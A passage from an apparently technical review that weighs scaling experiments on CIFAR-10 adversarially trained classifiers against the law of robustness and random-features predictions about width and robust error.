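Most of the networks described here don't fit their labels closely enough for the law of robustness to apply. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values per image, so n × d is about 154 million. The parameter counts in Gowal and colleagues' grid range from well below this number to well above it, and robust accuracy rises steadily with size, without a jump. With 100 million synthetic images, n × d is about 300 billion, roughly a thousand times the number of parameters in the largest network in the scaling study. The additional images made these networks more robust, because networks that stop training early or see each image once don't need to memorise noise. If robustness required n × d parameters, the additional images should have made them less robust. The experiments don't contradict the law, but they are evidence against using n × d as a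 target size for such networks.

The final error in Rice and colleagues' width experiment is the closest test of Hassani and Javanmard's prediction that unpenalised adversarial training eventually gets worse with width. The networks trained on the same images until they converged, and their final robust error fell with width beyond the peak. However, they used weight decay and learned their first layers, and either difference from the random features model could explain why they did better than predicted. Widening networks without weight decay and training each one to convergence would remove weight decay as an explanation.

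These networks are classifiers, so their gains from size cannot come from a shrinking output, as the gains in minimum-norm regression did under strong attacks. Their robust accuracies, mostly between 45 and 74 per cent, are also far above the 10 per cent they would get by always predicting the same label.

These studies made the networks larger while keeping the inputs the same. Of the exactly analysed models, only random features models grow in this way. The studies therefore don't test the plain linear models, which grow by adding input dimensions, or the latent variable models, which grow by adding measurements of the same scene, for instance through higher image resolution.
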